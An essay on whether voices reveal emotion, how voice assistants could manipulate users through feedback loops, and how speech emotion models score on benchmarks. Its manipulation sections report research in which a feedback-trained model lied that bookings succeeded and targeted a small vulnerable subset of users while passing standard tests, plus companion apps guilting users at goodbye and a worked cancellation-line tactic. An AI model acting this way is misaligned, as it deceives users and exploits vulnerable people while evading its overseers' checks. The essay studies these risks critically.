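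Juslin and Laukka counted a listener's answer as correct if it matched the emotion the speaker intended to express, and 87% of the studies used actors. Only 12% used natural speech, much of it from aviation accidents. *Good vibrations*, a review of positive vocal expressions, points out that actors give researchers more control and more accurate acoustic measurements. But an actor asked to sound sad is trying to make the sadness recognizable, so the results may not apply to someone who tells an assistant "I'm fine" to hide how they feel.

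Critics also object to the multiple-choice format. A listener who hears a growl and has to choose between "angry", "sad" and "happy" can get the answer by elimination. Barrett and colleagues note that matching tasks like this produce apparent agreement even for invented emotions with made-up expressions.

In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues played wordless emotional sounds to the Himba, an isolated ethnic group in north-western Namibia, and asked them to describe each one freely instead of choosing from set options. *Hearing emotion in voices*, on the website for co-author Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, summarises the results. The Himba's descriptions reached high agreement with the expected label only for amusement, at around 80%, about the same as for American listeners. The Himba also tended to name behaviours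 where Americans named feelings.

This evidence is not conclusive. An earlier team that included Ekman found that Himba listeners could match such sounds to stories about emotions better than chance. Gendron's group thinks those listeners could have succeeded by hearing only whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant, but the earlier team reanalysed its data and rejected that explanation. Free description is also a hard test, because someone who hears a scream and says "she is screaming" may well have recognised fear without mentioning it.

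Cowen's group has the most ambitious results on vocal bursts, which are wordless sounds such as gasps and chuckles. At the University of California, Berkeley, the group asked more than 1,000 people to rate over 2,000 recordings and found at least 24 distinct kinds of emotion, according to Discover's *These Are the 24 Sounds Humans Use to Communicate Without Words*. A later study used a neural network to analyse vocal bursts and people's judgements of them in the United States, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela. It again found 24 kinds, with 79% of their meaning preserved across the five countries, according to a summary of Brooks's *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior*.

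Hume AI, which has a commercial stake in the answer, presents this later study as its own work. A more important limitation is that the 79% figure measures what meanings people attribute to sounds, not whether the person who sighed was in fact tired or relieved. The title of *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* also indicates that vocal bursts are easier material than speech, at least for positive emotions, and people mostly talk to assistants in sentences.

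### Acted and spontaneous speech

*The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) is the best direct comparison of posed and spontaneous speech. The researchers collected 1,877 recordings of single sentences from 23 datasets in five European languages. Thirty-two listeners rated how genuine the emotion sounded in a sample of 117, from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed ones 2.66, although the researchers had matched the two sets for emotional intensity.

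The acoustic differences between posed and spontaneous speech were modest. The team compared 13 acoustic cues in 428 clips and tested whether each cue varied with emotion in the same way in both kinds of speech. The pattern differed for five cues at low intensity and three at medium intensity. Juslin and colleagues conclude that spontaneous speech carries emotion-specific patterns similar but not identical to those in actors' speech. This counts against the view that only actors produce such patterns. It is weaker evidence about what speakers felt, because the team relied largely on the emotion labels that came with each dataset, and some of those may only record what an annotator heard.

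They then asked 17 listeners to name the emotion in 60 spontaneous clips, choosing from eight emotions and "other". For high-intensity clips, an average of 72% of listeners chose the most popular answer. This fell to 58% at medium intensity and 46% at low intensity. Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 11%, but that level is too low, because they picked the "right" answer after seeing the votes. If 17 people choose at random among nine options, the most popular option will get about a quarter of the votes. The 72% is well above that, but the 46% is closer to it.

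Most everyday speech is probably closer to the low-intensity clips. The team looked for passages likely to contain emotion, but the average intensity across the whole collection was only 1.38 out of 4, and they excluded 781 clips because raters heard little or no emotion in them. Juslin and colleagues describe high-intensity spontaneous recordings as rare. If so, an assistant will mostly process the kind of speech that people agree on least.

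Emotion is harder to identify in short replies, because a quick "I'm fine" can end before a listener has heard enough. In *Speak or shout?* (2026), which tested Mandarin and Arabic speech, listeners needed about 0.6 seconds of their own language to identify sadness or anger, 0.85 seconds for fear and just over a second for happiness.

The vote does not show whether the majority was right about any of these spontaneous clips. Juslin and colleagues say they could not measure accuracy directly because, for many clips, nobody knew which emotion the speaker was supposed to be expressing.

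### A perfect score that is wrong about the speaker

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 people how they are, and all say "I'm fine". Two hundred of them are sad, and 40% of those sound flat. Of the 800 who are not sad, 20% also sound flat, because they are tired or distracted, or always talk that way. Annotators, who have only the recordings, label every flat voice "sad".

| | Labelled "sad" | Labelled "not sad" | Total |
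|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is sad | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Speaker is not sad | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the annotators agree completely and a classifier reproduces all of these labels, its test score is 100%. Yet only 80 of the 240 people it labels "sad" are sad, and it misses 120 of the 200 who are. It is right about 720 of the 1,000 speakers, fewer than the 800 a program would get right by always answering "not sad".

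More recordings labelled by the same annotators would not help, because the classifier already reproduces their judgement perfectly. Benchmark scores have the same limitation whenever listeners supply the labels.

The flat voice is still some evidence of sadness in this example, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%. That may justify a follow-up question, but not a note of depression in a medical record.

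Real voices could be more or less informative than this. People have reasons to sound different from how they feel. Every culture has display rules, norms about which expressions suit which occasion, and Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues (2025), in *When to Laugh, When to Cry*, studied such norms for laughs, sighs and groans in four cultures. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* uses evolutionary theory to argue that whether an emotion has an outward expression depends on whether showing it tended to be beneficial. Envy and regret, for example, appear to have no facial expression of their own. A neutral voice is therefore poor evidence that someone feels nothing.

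### What critics conclude, and the reply

Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use automated analysis of faces to decide what people feel, however sophisticated the algorithm. They are concerned about uses where a mistake does real damage. For example, American security agencies have trained staff to look for supposed facial signs of emotion, and jurors judge a defendant's remorse partly by facial movements. Critics of voice analysis likewise consider it premature to use in hiring, policing and other decisions with serious consequences, and the recitals of the EU's AI Act mention similar scientific doubts.

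This argument seems right for consequential decisions, even on a fairly optimistic reading of the evidence. If a system scores a job applicant as "anxious", the applicant has no good way to disprove the score, nor does the employer have a good way to check it. The evidence does not support the broader claim that voices carry no information about emotion. A system with invalid labels could also still do harm, because a company could exploit whatever those labels happen to predict.

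Defenders reply that critics are attacking a crude version of the technology that takes one cue and returns one label. In a commentary on the review of faces, Cowen, Jessica Tracy and others accept that expressions do not match six emotions one-to-one. They propose measuring voice, head and body movements along with the face, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. An experiment in Barrett and colleagues' own review suggests why this might work. Researchers promised preschool children a reward, then gave them something disappointing, such as cheap, broken sunglasses. The children smiled and said thank you, but they often looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift, all of which a system measuring only smiles would have missed.

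An assistant might also do better by comparing a person's voice with how that person normally sounds. In the example, the annotators wrongly labelled 160 people "sad". Suppose that half of them always talk in a flat voice, and that the assistant learns to discount this without losing any of the correct labels. It would then label 160 people "sad" and be right about 80 of them, which is half instead of a third. It would still miss the 120 sad people whose voices gave no sign of it.

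Barrett and colleagues want much the same research. They recommend following individuals closely across many situations, recording their face, posture, tone of voice and bodily signals, and asking them to describe what they experienced. They think measurements taken in context might eventually make it possible to identify emotions, as companies want to do. So the disagreement is partly about whether products should wait for the research.

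To test convincingly whether a system can read emotion from voices, researchers would record ordinary conversations, ask the speakers soon afterwards how they had felt, and then try the system on new people in new situations. They would need to report false positives, which most of the face studies left out. They would also have to treat the speakers' own reports as the truth, though these are imperfect, especially from people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify their own emotions. When such a person says "I'm fine" and the system's reading differs, it may be impossible to establish which is right.

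## The case that the main danger is manipulation

People who see manipulation as the main danger think that how accurately a system reads a speaker's feelings matters less than supporters and critics of emotion sensing assume. A company can profit from a pause or a sigh without knowing what it means, as long as it learns which reply works best after one.

### The feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI breaks the mechanism into four steps: try to influence someone, sense the reaction, adjust the tactics, and repeat. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) compares this to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat adjusts the heating. In a conversation, a sponsor sets the objective, a microphone picks up the reaction, and the assistant adjusts what it says.

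Suppose a voice assistant is selling an extended warranty. It gives the price, and the customer says "okay" after a long pause. The assistant then speaks more slowly and warmly, and talks about peace of mind instead of money. It keeps this style if the customer's next answer comes quickly and tries another if the customer sighs. At ten seconds per exchange, a five-minute call allows 30 adjustments. A full-duplex model, which can listen while it speaks, can also adjust mid-sentence.

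Engineers would write this as a control problem:

$$b_t = f(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad a_t = (w_t, v_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t), \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the signal at turn $t$: the user's words and how they sounded. The state estimate $b_t$ is whatever the system carries forward about the user, which could be a label such as "hesitant" or the model's internal vectors. The reply $a_t$ consists of words $w_t$ and a voice $v_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing a reply, and training adjusts it to maximize the reward $r_t$ over the $T$ turns of the conversation.

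A text chatbot can run the same loop, but speech gives an assistant more information about the user and more ways to respond. Speakers can't edit out a hesitation before the assistant hears it, as they could when typing a message. The assistant can also vary how it speaks. Dindar and colleagues gave Sympatheia, their emotion-sensitive assistant, different arousal values for the user. Those values had a correlation of 0.46 with how much the pitch varied in its replies, compared with 0.08 for the model they started from.

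Researchers have already built a benign version of the loop in text. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, describe a system that helps users complete practical tasks. At each turn it assigns the user one of seven emotion labels, chooses one of five emotional stances (such as compassionate or enthusiastic) and writes a reply. In training, a simulated user reacts to several alternative replies to the same message. Each reply earns

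$$\tilde r = \frac{M(\tilde e) - \mathbb{E}[M(\tilde e)]}{\sigma\big(M(\tilde e)\big)}$$

where $\tilde e$ is the user's next emotion, $M$ scores it as +1, 0 or −1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the alternatives. A reply therefore scores well if it leaves the user happier than the other replies would have. Another stage of training rewards completing the task. Overall, using these coarse emotion labels improved both task success and users' ratings. A company could replace $M$ with a score for agreeing to renew a contract and keep the rest of the method.

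### What counts as manipulation

Adjusting to someone's reactions is not manipulation in itself, since a good teacher does it too. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

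Under this definition, persuasion (offering reasons) and coercion (removing every acceptable alternative) are not manipulation, because both happen in the open. Deception is one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone covertly. Some nudges can also be manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, even if its benefits justify it.

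The weaknesses that manipulation can exploit include personal fears and circumstances as well as the biases most people share. Tone of voice could also reveal temporary weaknesses. For example, a caller who would refuse an offer in the morning might accept it at the end of a bad day.

The definition's requirements that manipulation be intentional and hidden fit a trained assistant badly. A model can learn an exploitative tactic that nobody at the company chose, so there may be no intention to find. A companion chatbot can also use guilt openly, by telling a lonely user it will be heartbroken if they leave. Susser and colleagues would call this an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden, which seems too generous if the user stays. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) centres its definition on exploiting vulnerabilities and describes manipulation as often, but not always,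 covert.

Manipulation is better defined more broadly here, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. An assistant can explain a refund policy in a warm voice without manipulating the caller, but it is manipulative if it uses that voice because the caller sounds tired and is likely to give up on the refund.

Susser and colleagues regard the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to their article, argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it. Similarly, an experiment that demonstrates the feedback loop does not establish how much the loop harms people.

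### Three routes to harm

Manipulation would most obviously come from an operator who wants to exploit people. Rosenberg, for example, describes a corporate sponsor or a state setting the system's objective. Susser and colleagues recount a precedent from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure, stressed or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

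Harm can also come from the choice of metric. A manager might measure an assistant's success by session length, because people presumably spend longer with a product they like. Staff then test several versions and keep the one with the longest sessions. That version may keep users talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody involved wanted that.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, which is when a session-length metric would matter most. The researchers had GPT-4o write the user's side of conversations with the apps, then sent a goodbye after the chatbot's fourth reply. They sorted the manipulative responses into six tactics, including implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot and carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. A session-length metric would reward these tactics,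 but the transcripts can't show that one produced them. A developer could also have written them in, or the model could have picked them up from its training text.

Finally, a model can learn to manipulate in training without anyone intending it, because the developer may reward something that looks harmless, such as users' approval or firm commitments. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes training a persuasion agent with a reward for securing a donation and a penalty if the donor changes their mind. This rewards the agent for discouraging second thoughts, even if a charity using it only wants reliable pledges.

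The remedy depends on how the manipulation arises. Penalties can deter an operator who wants to exploit people, and a company can replace a metric that rewards it. If a model learned to manipulate in training, the company's instructions and objective may both look fine, so someone has to examine how the model behaves with different users.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether training on user feedback can make a model manipulative. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and put it in four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking assistance, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The settings had 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts in total. Other language models simulated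 the users and rated the replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

In the first tests, harmful behavior could win over every simulated user, and the model learned to use it within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking setting, where users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, it told them their bookings had succeeded.

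Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behave appropriately with everyone else. The opening prompts described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model apparently needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups.

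Attempts to fix the problem worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training material did little for the therapy model, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the harmful behaviour. This is unsurprising if only 2% of users trigger it, because 1,000 conversations with randomly chosen users would include only about 20 of them, and a general test may contain none of the relevant cues.

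The experiment shows what this kind of training does if exploitable users exist, but not how many exist, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users themselves. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried longer ones of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. All the conversations were in text, so the model never had to identify a vulnerable user by voice.

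Later work fills in some of these gaps. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a simulated listener over conversations of up to six turns, and tested it on conversations of up to ten. After each turn, out of the persuader's sight, they put three yes/no questions to the model playing the listener, including whether it felt more open to the proposal. With $B_t$ as the average of $p^{\text{yes}} - p^{\text{no}}$ over the three questions, the reward for a turn was

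$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

The persuader therefore earned credit both for each shift in the listener's view and for the final decision. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, against 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. Rejections were similarly rare for all systems, at 4% to 11%, so the systems differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision.

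This is text-based persuasion of a simulated listener, and some of it may be legitimate. It still shows the value of feedback on every turn. A company can't read a real customer's beliefs from a list of probabilities, but it could use the tone of the customer's next reply as a rough substitute. The customer's voice would then provide both the estimate of their state and the reward signal.

*EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this type of training to speech. Its reward model takes the user's audio, the inferred emotion and the spoken reply. It scores the reply's content from 0 to 5 and its delivery as 1 if the emotion suits the user's state and 0 if not, so training shapes both the words and the voice. However, the aim is empathy, and the reward model learned from constructed examples of good and bad replies, not from users' reactions. The paper makes a spoken version of the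 Williams experiment look feasible, but does not carry it out.

A reward model that receives audio may also fail to use the speaker's tone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, found this problem in audio models that judge spoken replies. People find the task hard too. When only the speaker's tone determined which of two replies was right, human listeners had a median score of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant trained with a judge that ignores tone would learn little about exploiting it. But a company that wants sales doesn't need a judge, because it can train the assistant on records of who buys.

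### A false reading that still pays

Suppose 1,000 customers phone a company to cancel a subscription. The figures in this example are illustrative. The company's voice assistant can make a plain offer of a discount or a soft offer, which is the same discount offered in a slower, warmer voice with a suggestion to "leave things as they are for now".

The software labels 300 callers "hesitant" because they pause for more than a second before confirming that they want to cancel. In a survey afterwards, 30% of both the callers who paused and those who didn't say they had felt unsure about cancelling, so the label is useless as a reading of emotion. Many of the callers who paused were cooking or looking after a child, and distracted people tended to accept whatever was easiest.

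| | Callers | Stay after plain offer | Stay after soft offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 300 | 60 (20%) | 105 (35%) |
| Did not pause | 700 | 105 (15%) | 56 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 165 | 161 |

If the assistant makes every caller the same offer, the plain offer does slightly better than the soft one and keeps 165 of 1,000 customers. Making the soft offer only to callers who paused keeps 210, even though the pause carries no information about how unsure they feel.

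The signal can also be noisy. Suppose the software puts a share $\varepsilon$ of each group in the wrong category. The company then gains up to 45 customers from the callers who paused, and loses up to 49 by annoying brisk callers with the soft offer:

$$\text{extra customers} = 45(1-\varepsilon) - 49\,\varepsilon = 45 - 94\,\varepsilon$$

If the software puts 20% of callers in the wrong category, the company still keeps about 26 extra customers. The advantage disappears only when the error rate reaches about 48%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

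The company doesn't need to know why any of this works. It can pick one of the two offers at random on each of a few thousand calls and record who stays. It has an exact record of who cancelled, whereas emotion researchers rarely know what a speaker felt.

In general, a signal is useful to an operator if the most profitable reply depends on it, even if the signal doesn't reflect the speaker's true emotion. Barrett and colleagues' objections to emotion labels may therefore be entirely correct without removing the risk of manipulation. Those objections also don't apply to a model that senses emotion implicitly, because it doesn't produce labels.

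Weak signals do limit the damage. If callers who paused had responded to both offers the same way as everyone else, the pause would have been as useless to the company as it was to the emotion researcher. A reading that correctly identifies an emotion could also be more dangerous than one that only predicts how callers will respond, because a system that could identify loneliness might exploit it in a new situation without first running thousands of trials.

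It is debatable how many of the 45 extra customers the company manipulated, since some may be glad of the discount. A reasonable test is whether they would still have stayed if the assistant had told them why it softened its voice. People who stammer or are speaking a second language may also pause more and so get the soft offer more often, in which case the company would be targeting them without having decided to.

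### Adaptation, competition and human salespeople

One objection is that people will learn to resist. If callers who pause come to distrust the soft voice, and the share who stay falls from 35% to 20%, the company gains nothing from using it. Liu and colleagues built such resistance into their simulated listeners. Pressure made the listeners more stubborn, and a strategy stopped working on them permanently if the persuader used it more than twice without progress. Every persuader they tested lost ground on at least 15% of its turns. The untrained model lost ground most often, on 36.1% of its turns, so training also taught the persuader to provoke less resistance.

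Real people may be harder to predict than simulated ones that follow fixed rules, but they can adapt only to what they notice, and a caller who hears one version of a conversation has nothing to compare it with. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, adds that a platform could remember what worked on someone across many conversations while appearing as a different character each time. Finding out how quickly people adapt requires experiments that measure how expressive voices affect real listeners.

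Another objection is that competition and reputation will restrain companies. This is fairly convincing for a general assistant that people can easily replace, especially if they pay for it and would be angry to learn that it had exploited them. It is less convincing for a cancellation line, because the caller has to deal with that company's assistant to leave. If each retained customer is worth £240 over the following year, the 45 extra customers in the example bring in £10,800 per 1,000 calls. To deter the company, damage to its reputation would have to cost more than that, and customers won't react to a tactic they don't discover. Competition could make matters worse if investors compare companies by retention or time spent.

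The strongest objection is that human salespeople already do all this. Rosenberg concedes that his four steps describe what people usually call a conversation. His main reply is that machines will be more perceptive than people, able to detect faint facial movements and changes in blood flow. Those examples concern faces, and the evidence on voices gives little reason to expect a machine to detect feelings that a person is hiding.

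His later chapter has a better answer, which doesn't depend on superhuman perception. A customer can sometimes tell that a salesperson is bluffing or uncomfortable, but an assistant's voice conveys whatever emotion the system has selected. A company can also train one policy on the results of every call and use it with every customer, whereas a salesperson learns mostly from their own calls and may feel sorry for the customer. Even without these differences, the comparison with salespeople supports holding assistants to at least the same rules.

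Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact on a user. The ban would cover the cancellation line even if its "hesitant" label was inaccurate, whereas a rule limited to emotion recognition might not. A ban would be harder to enforce against a model that had learned the loop in training, and a broad version could also prohibit a health assistant from trying different ways of encouraging someone to take their medicine. The EU's AI Act more narrowly prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

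## How accurately current models hear emotion

A company can profit from misreading a caller's emotion, but a user who wants comfort or help needs the assistant to read it correctly. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a system's answers with labels from human listeners, rather than with what the speaker felt.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose listeners have labelled 1,000 clips: 800 neutral, 120 sad and 80 angry. Program A labels every clip neutral. Program B analyses the sound and correctly labels 620 of the neutral clips, 80 of the sad ones and 60 of the angry ones. Accuracy, the share of all clips labelled correctly, is 80% for A and 76% for B, even though A identifies none of the sad or angry clips.

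The F1 score helps correct this. For sadness, it is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of sad clips the program finds) and precision (the share of its "sad" labels that are right). Program B finds 80 of the 120 sad clips, a recall of 67%. But it labels 195 clips "sad", so its precision is only 41% and its F1 is 0.51. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as neutral speech.

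| | A: always "neutral" | B: analyses the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| F1, neutral | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| F1, sad | 0 | 0.51 |
| F1, angry | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Real results show the same problem. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) compared ways of correcting for rare emotions when training a recogniser on natural speech. Two versions had the same macro-F1, 0.338, but their accuracies were 48.7% and 59.2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 59.2% accuracy for a system that is no better at recognising the rarer emotions.

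For valence and arousal, which are scales, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the system's scores and $y$ the listeners' ratings, with means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$. A CCC of 1 means the two match exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if the scores are consistently too high or too bunched together. Suppose listeners rate the arousal of three clips as 1, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale:

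| System's scores | Ordinary correlation | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 0 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

The system in the top row gives every clip the average rating, much as Program A labels every clip neutral, and it scores zero.

### Scores on natural speech

The best-known recent test on natural speech is a 2025 challenge at Interspeech, a speech research conference. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), 93 research teams took part. The clips came from podcasts, and at least five online annotators labelled each one. The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each of eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. One task was to name the emotion, and the other was to score arousal, valence and dominance (how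 much in control the speaker sounds).

| Measure | Organisers' baseline | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, eight categories | 0.329 | 0.432 |
| CCC, arousal | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| CCC, valence | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| CCC, dominance | 0.478 | 0.498 |

Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) won the first task with *MEDUSA*, which combined 14 models that used both the sound and an automatic transcript. Its accuracy was 43%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) won the second task with the system described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, which improved only modestly on an already fairly good baseline.

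Progress on this test since then looks slow. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (*ABHINAYA*, 2025) finished training one part of their system after the deadline, and the organisers then scored it at 0.440. A 2026 thesis that covers the same system, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, still lists that score as the state of the art.

The test is harder than everyday use in one way and easier in another. Neutral clips outnumbered fearful ones 26 to 1 in the training data but not in the test, so a system could not do well there by favouring "neutral". *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-model system had an accuracy of 57% but a macro-F1 of just 0.431 on the unbalanced development data. The test was easier than everyday use because the organisers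 left out every clip on which the annotators could not agree. Such clips made up about 19% of the training data, and a product has to handle them too.

Some emotions are much harder for models to recognize than others. On a balanced validation set, Dutta and colleagues' system had an F1 score of 0.63 for happiness, 0.56 for sadness and 0.51 for anger, but only 0.26 for fear and 0.23 for contempt.

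They also tested how much of the emotion was in the words. A language model given only an automatic transcript, with no special training for the task, reached a macro-F1 of 0.328, compared with 0.344 and 0.377 for their two speech-only models. The language model did better on fear, scoring 0.29 against 0.12 and 0.17. Even a cascaded assistant, which converts speech to text before processing it, can therefore pick up a good deal of emotion from what people say.

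### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Emotion recognisers do much better on acted recordings than on podcasts. *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning* (Shi, Mi and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 for a model trained on IEMOCAP, a set of dialogues between actors, and 0.42 for the same design trained on podcasts.

Much of that gap comes from the number of options, since the acted test had four categories and the podcast test had eight. Juslin and Laukka's formula allows a rough comparison by converting scores to a scale on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. On average, the system found 80% of the instances of each emotion in the acted test and 49% in the podcast test, which convert to 0.92 and 0.87. Natural speech is still harder, but the gap is smaller than in the original percentages.

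The words of a script can also reveal the emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on transcripts alone. Given the same six options for each dataset, the model picked the correct emotion 82% of the time for eNTERFACE'05, in which speakers recite sentences written to express an emotion, and 54% of the time for unscripted opinion videos. A high score on acted speech may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model uses the voice.

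### EmoNet-Voice

People who use voice assistants will show many states that an eight-category test leaves out, such as confusion, fatigue and embarrassment. *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with 40 categories, including some that researchers could hardly record ethically, such as shame and intoxication.

The benchmark contains only synthetic speech. Its developers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model to act as if it were auditioning for a film and perform a text designed to evoke a particular emotion. They asked for strong emotion from the start, natural changes in rhythm and volume, and sounds such as laughs or sighs where they fitted. This produced more than 4,500 hours of speech in English, German, Spanish and French, using 11 voices. From these recordings, they selected 12,600 clips, averaging about ten seconds, for the benchmark.

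Six experts, each with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology, labelled the clips. Each clip came with one of the 40 emotions named, and the experts rated that emotion as absent (0), mildly present (1) or intensely present (2). Two experts rated every clip without seeing each other's answers. If both heard the emotion, a third expert rated the clip. A random selection of other clips also received extra ratings.

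The experts often disagreed. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.14. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the 40 categories, which is plausible. But the ratings are still an unreliable reference for the benchmark, because a model can't agree closely with all the experts when they disagree with one another.

The team asked models to rate the same emotions from 0 to 10 and correlated their ratings with the experts'. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.417, and GPT-4o's audio model 0.337. The team's own two models scored 0.418 and 0.415, but they had an advantage because they had trained on the larger collection the benchmark came from. Hume AI's model scored 0.274, but this low score is hard to interpret because the model accepted only short clips, covered fewer of the emotions and gave no rating for 39% of the samples.

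Averaged over the models, the correlation was highest for teasing (0.62), embarrassment (0.59) and anger (0.54). It was lowest for concentration and emotional numbness (both 0.12) and contentment (0.15). Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that models detect high-arousal emotions and miss quiet ones. This is only partly right, because sadness and helplessness (both 0.46) scored higher than elation (0.40). Still, the weak results for numbness, distress (0.33) and fatigue (0.35) weaken the safety argument, which depends on assistants noticing people who sound flat or worn out.

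The use of synthetic speech limits what can be concluded from these scores. A single model generated the clips to imitate an actor performing an emotion, and a recogniser could learn the conventions of those imitations without being able to recognise emotion in a real person who mumbles or hides a feeling. Eleven voices cannot represent the range of ages, accents and speech conditions among users. Because no one felt the emotions in the clips, the benchmark also can't be used to check a recogniser's reading against a speaker's own account.

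### When the words and the tone disagree

A flat "I'm fine" is a small conflict between words and tone. Several teams have tested which one general speech models follow.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors had spoken with different emotions. From the sound alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the other models did worse. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, the models scored between 16% and 23%, below the 33% they would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

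In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on speech whose tone often conflicted with its words. They used speech synthesisers to produce 104 sentences, each in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral voice, and told the models to judge only the tone. When a sentence named an emotion outright, the models' answers matched the words 80% to 100% of the time and the voice only 25% to 29%. A model that ignored the voice entirely would still match it 25% of the time, because the voice and the words agree in one clip out of four.

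Human listeners identified the intended emotion in only 39% to 62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser. But a classifier that used only the acoustics got about half of the clips right, so the sound carried information about emotion that the speech models made little use of.

A model can also encode a feature of the voice and then disregard it. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings with text that contradicted the voice, such as a claim that a female speaker was male. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of cases. A linear probe of one model, Qwen2-Audio, identified the speaker's gender perfectly, which shows that the model had encoded it. When the researchers blocked the text's influence on the model's free-form answers, the share of those answers that followed the text fell from 100%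 to 38%. The probe tested gender, and emotion may be harder to recover. Assistants also don't usually receive false written descriptions of their users, but the result is consistent with the drop in EmoOmni's scores when it received a transcript.

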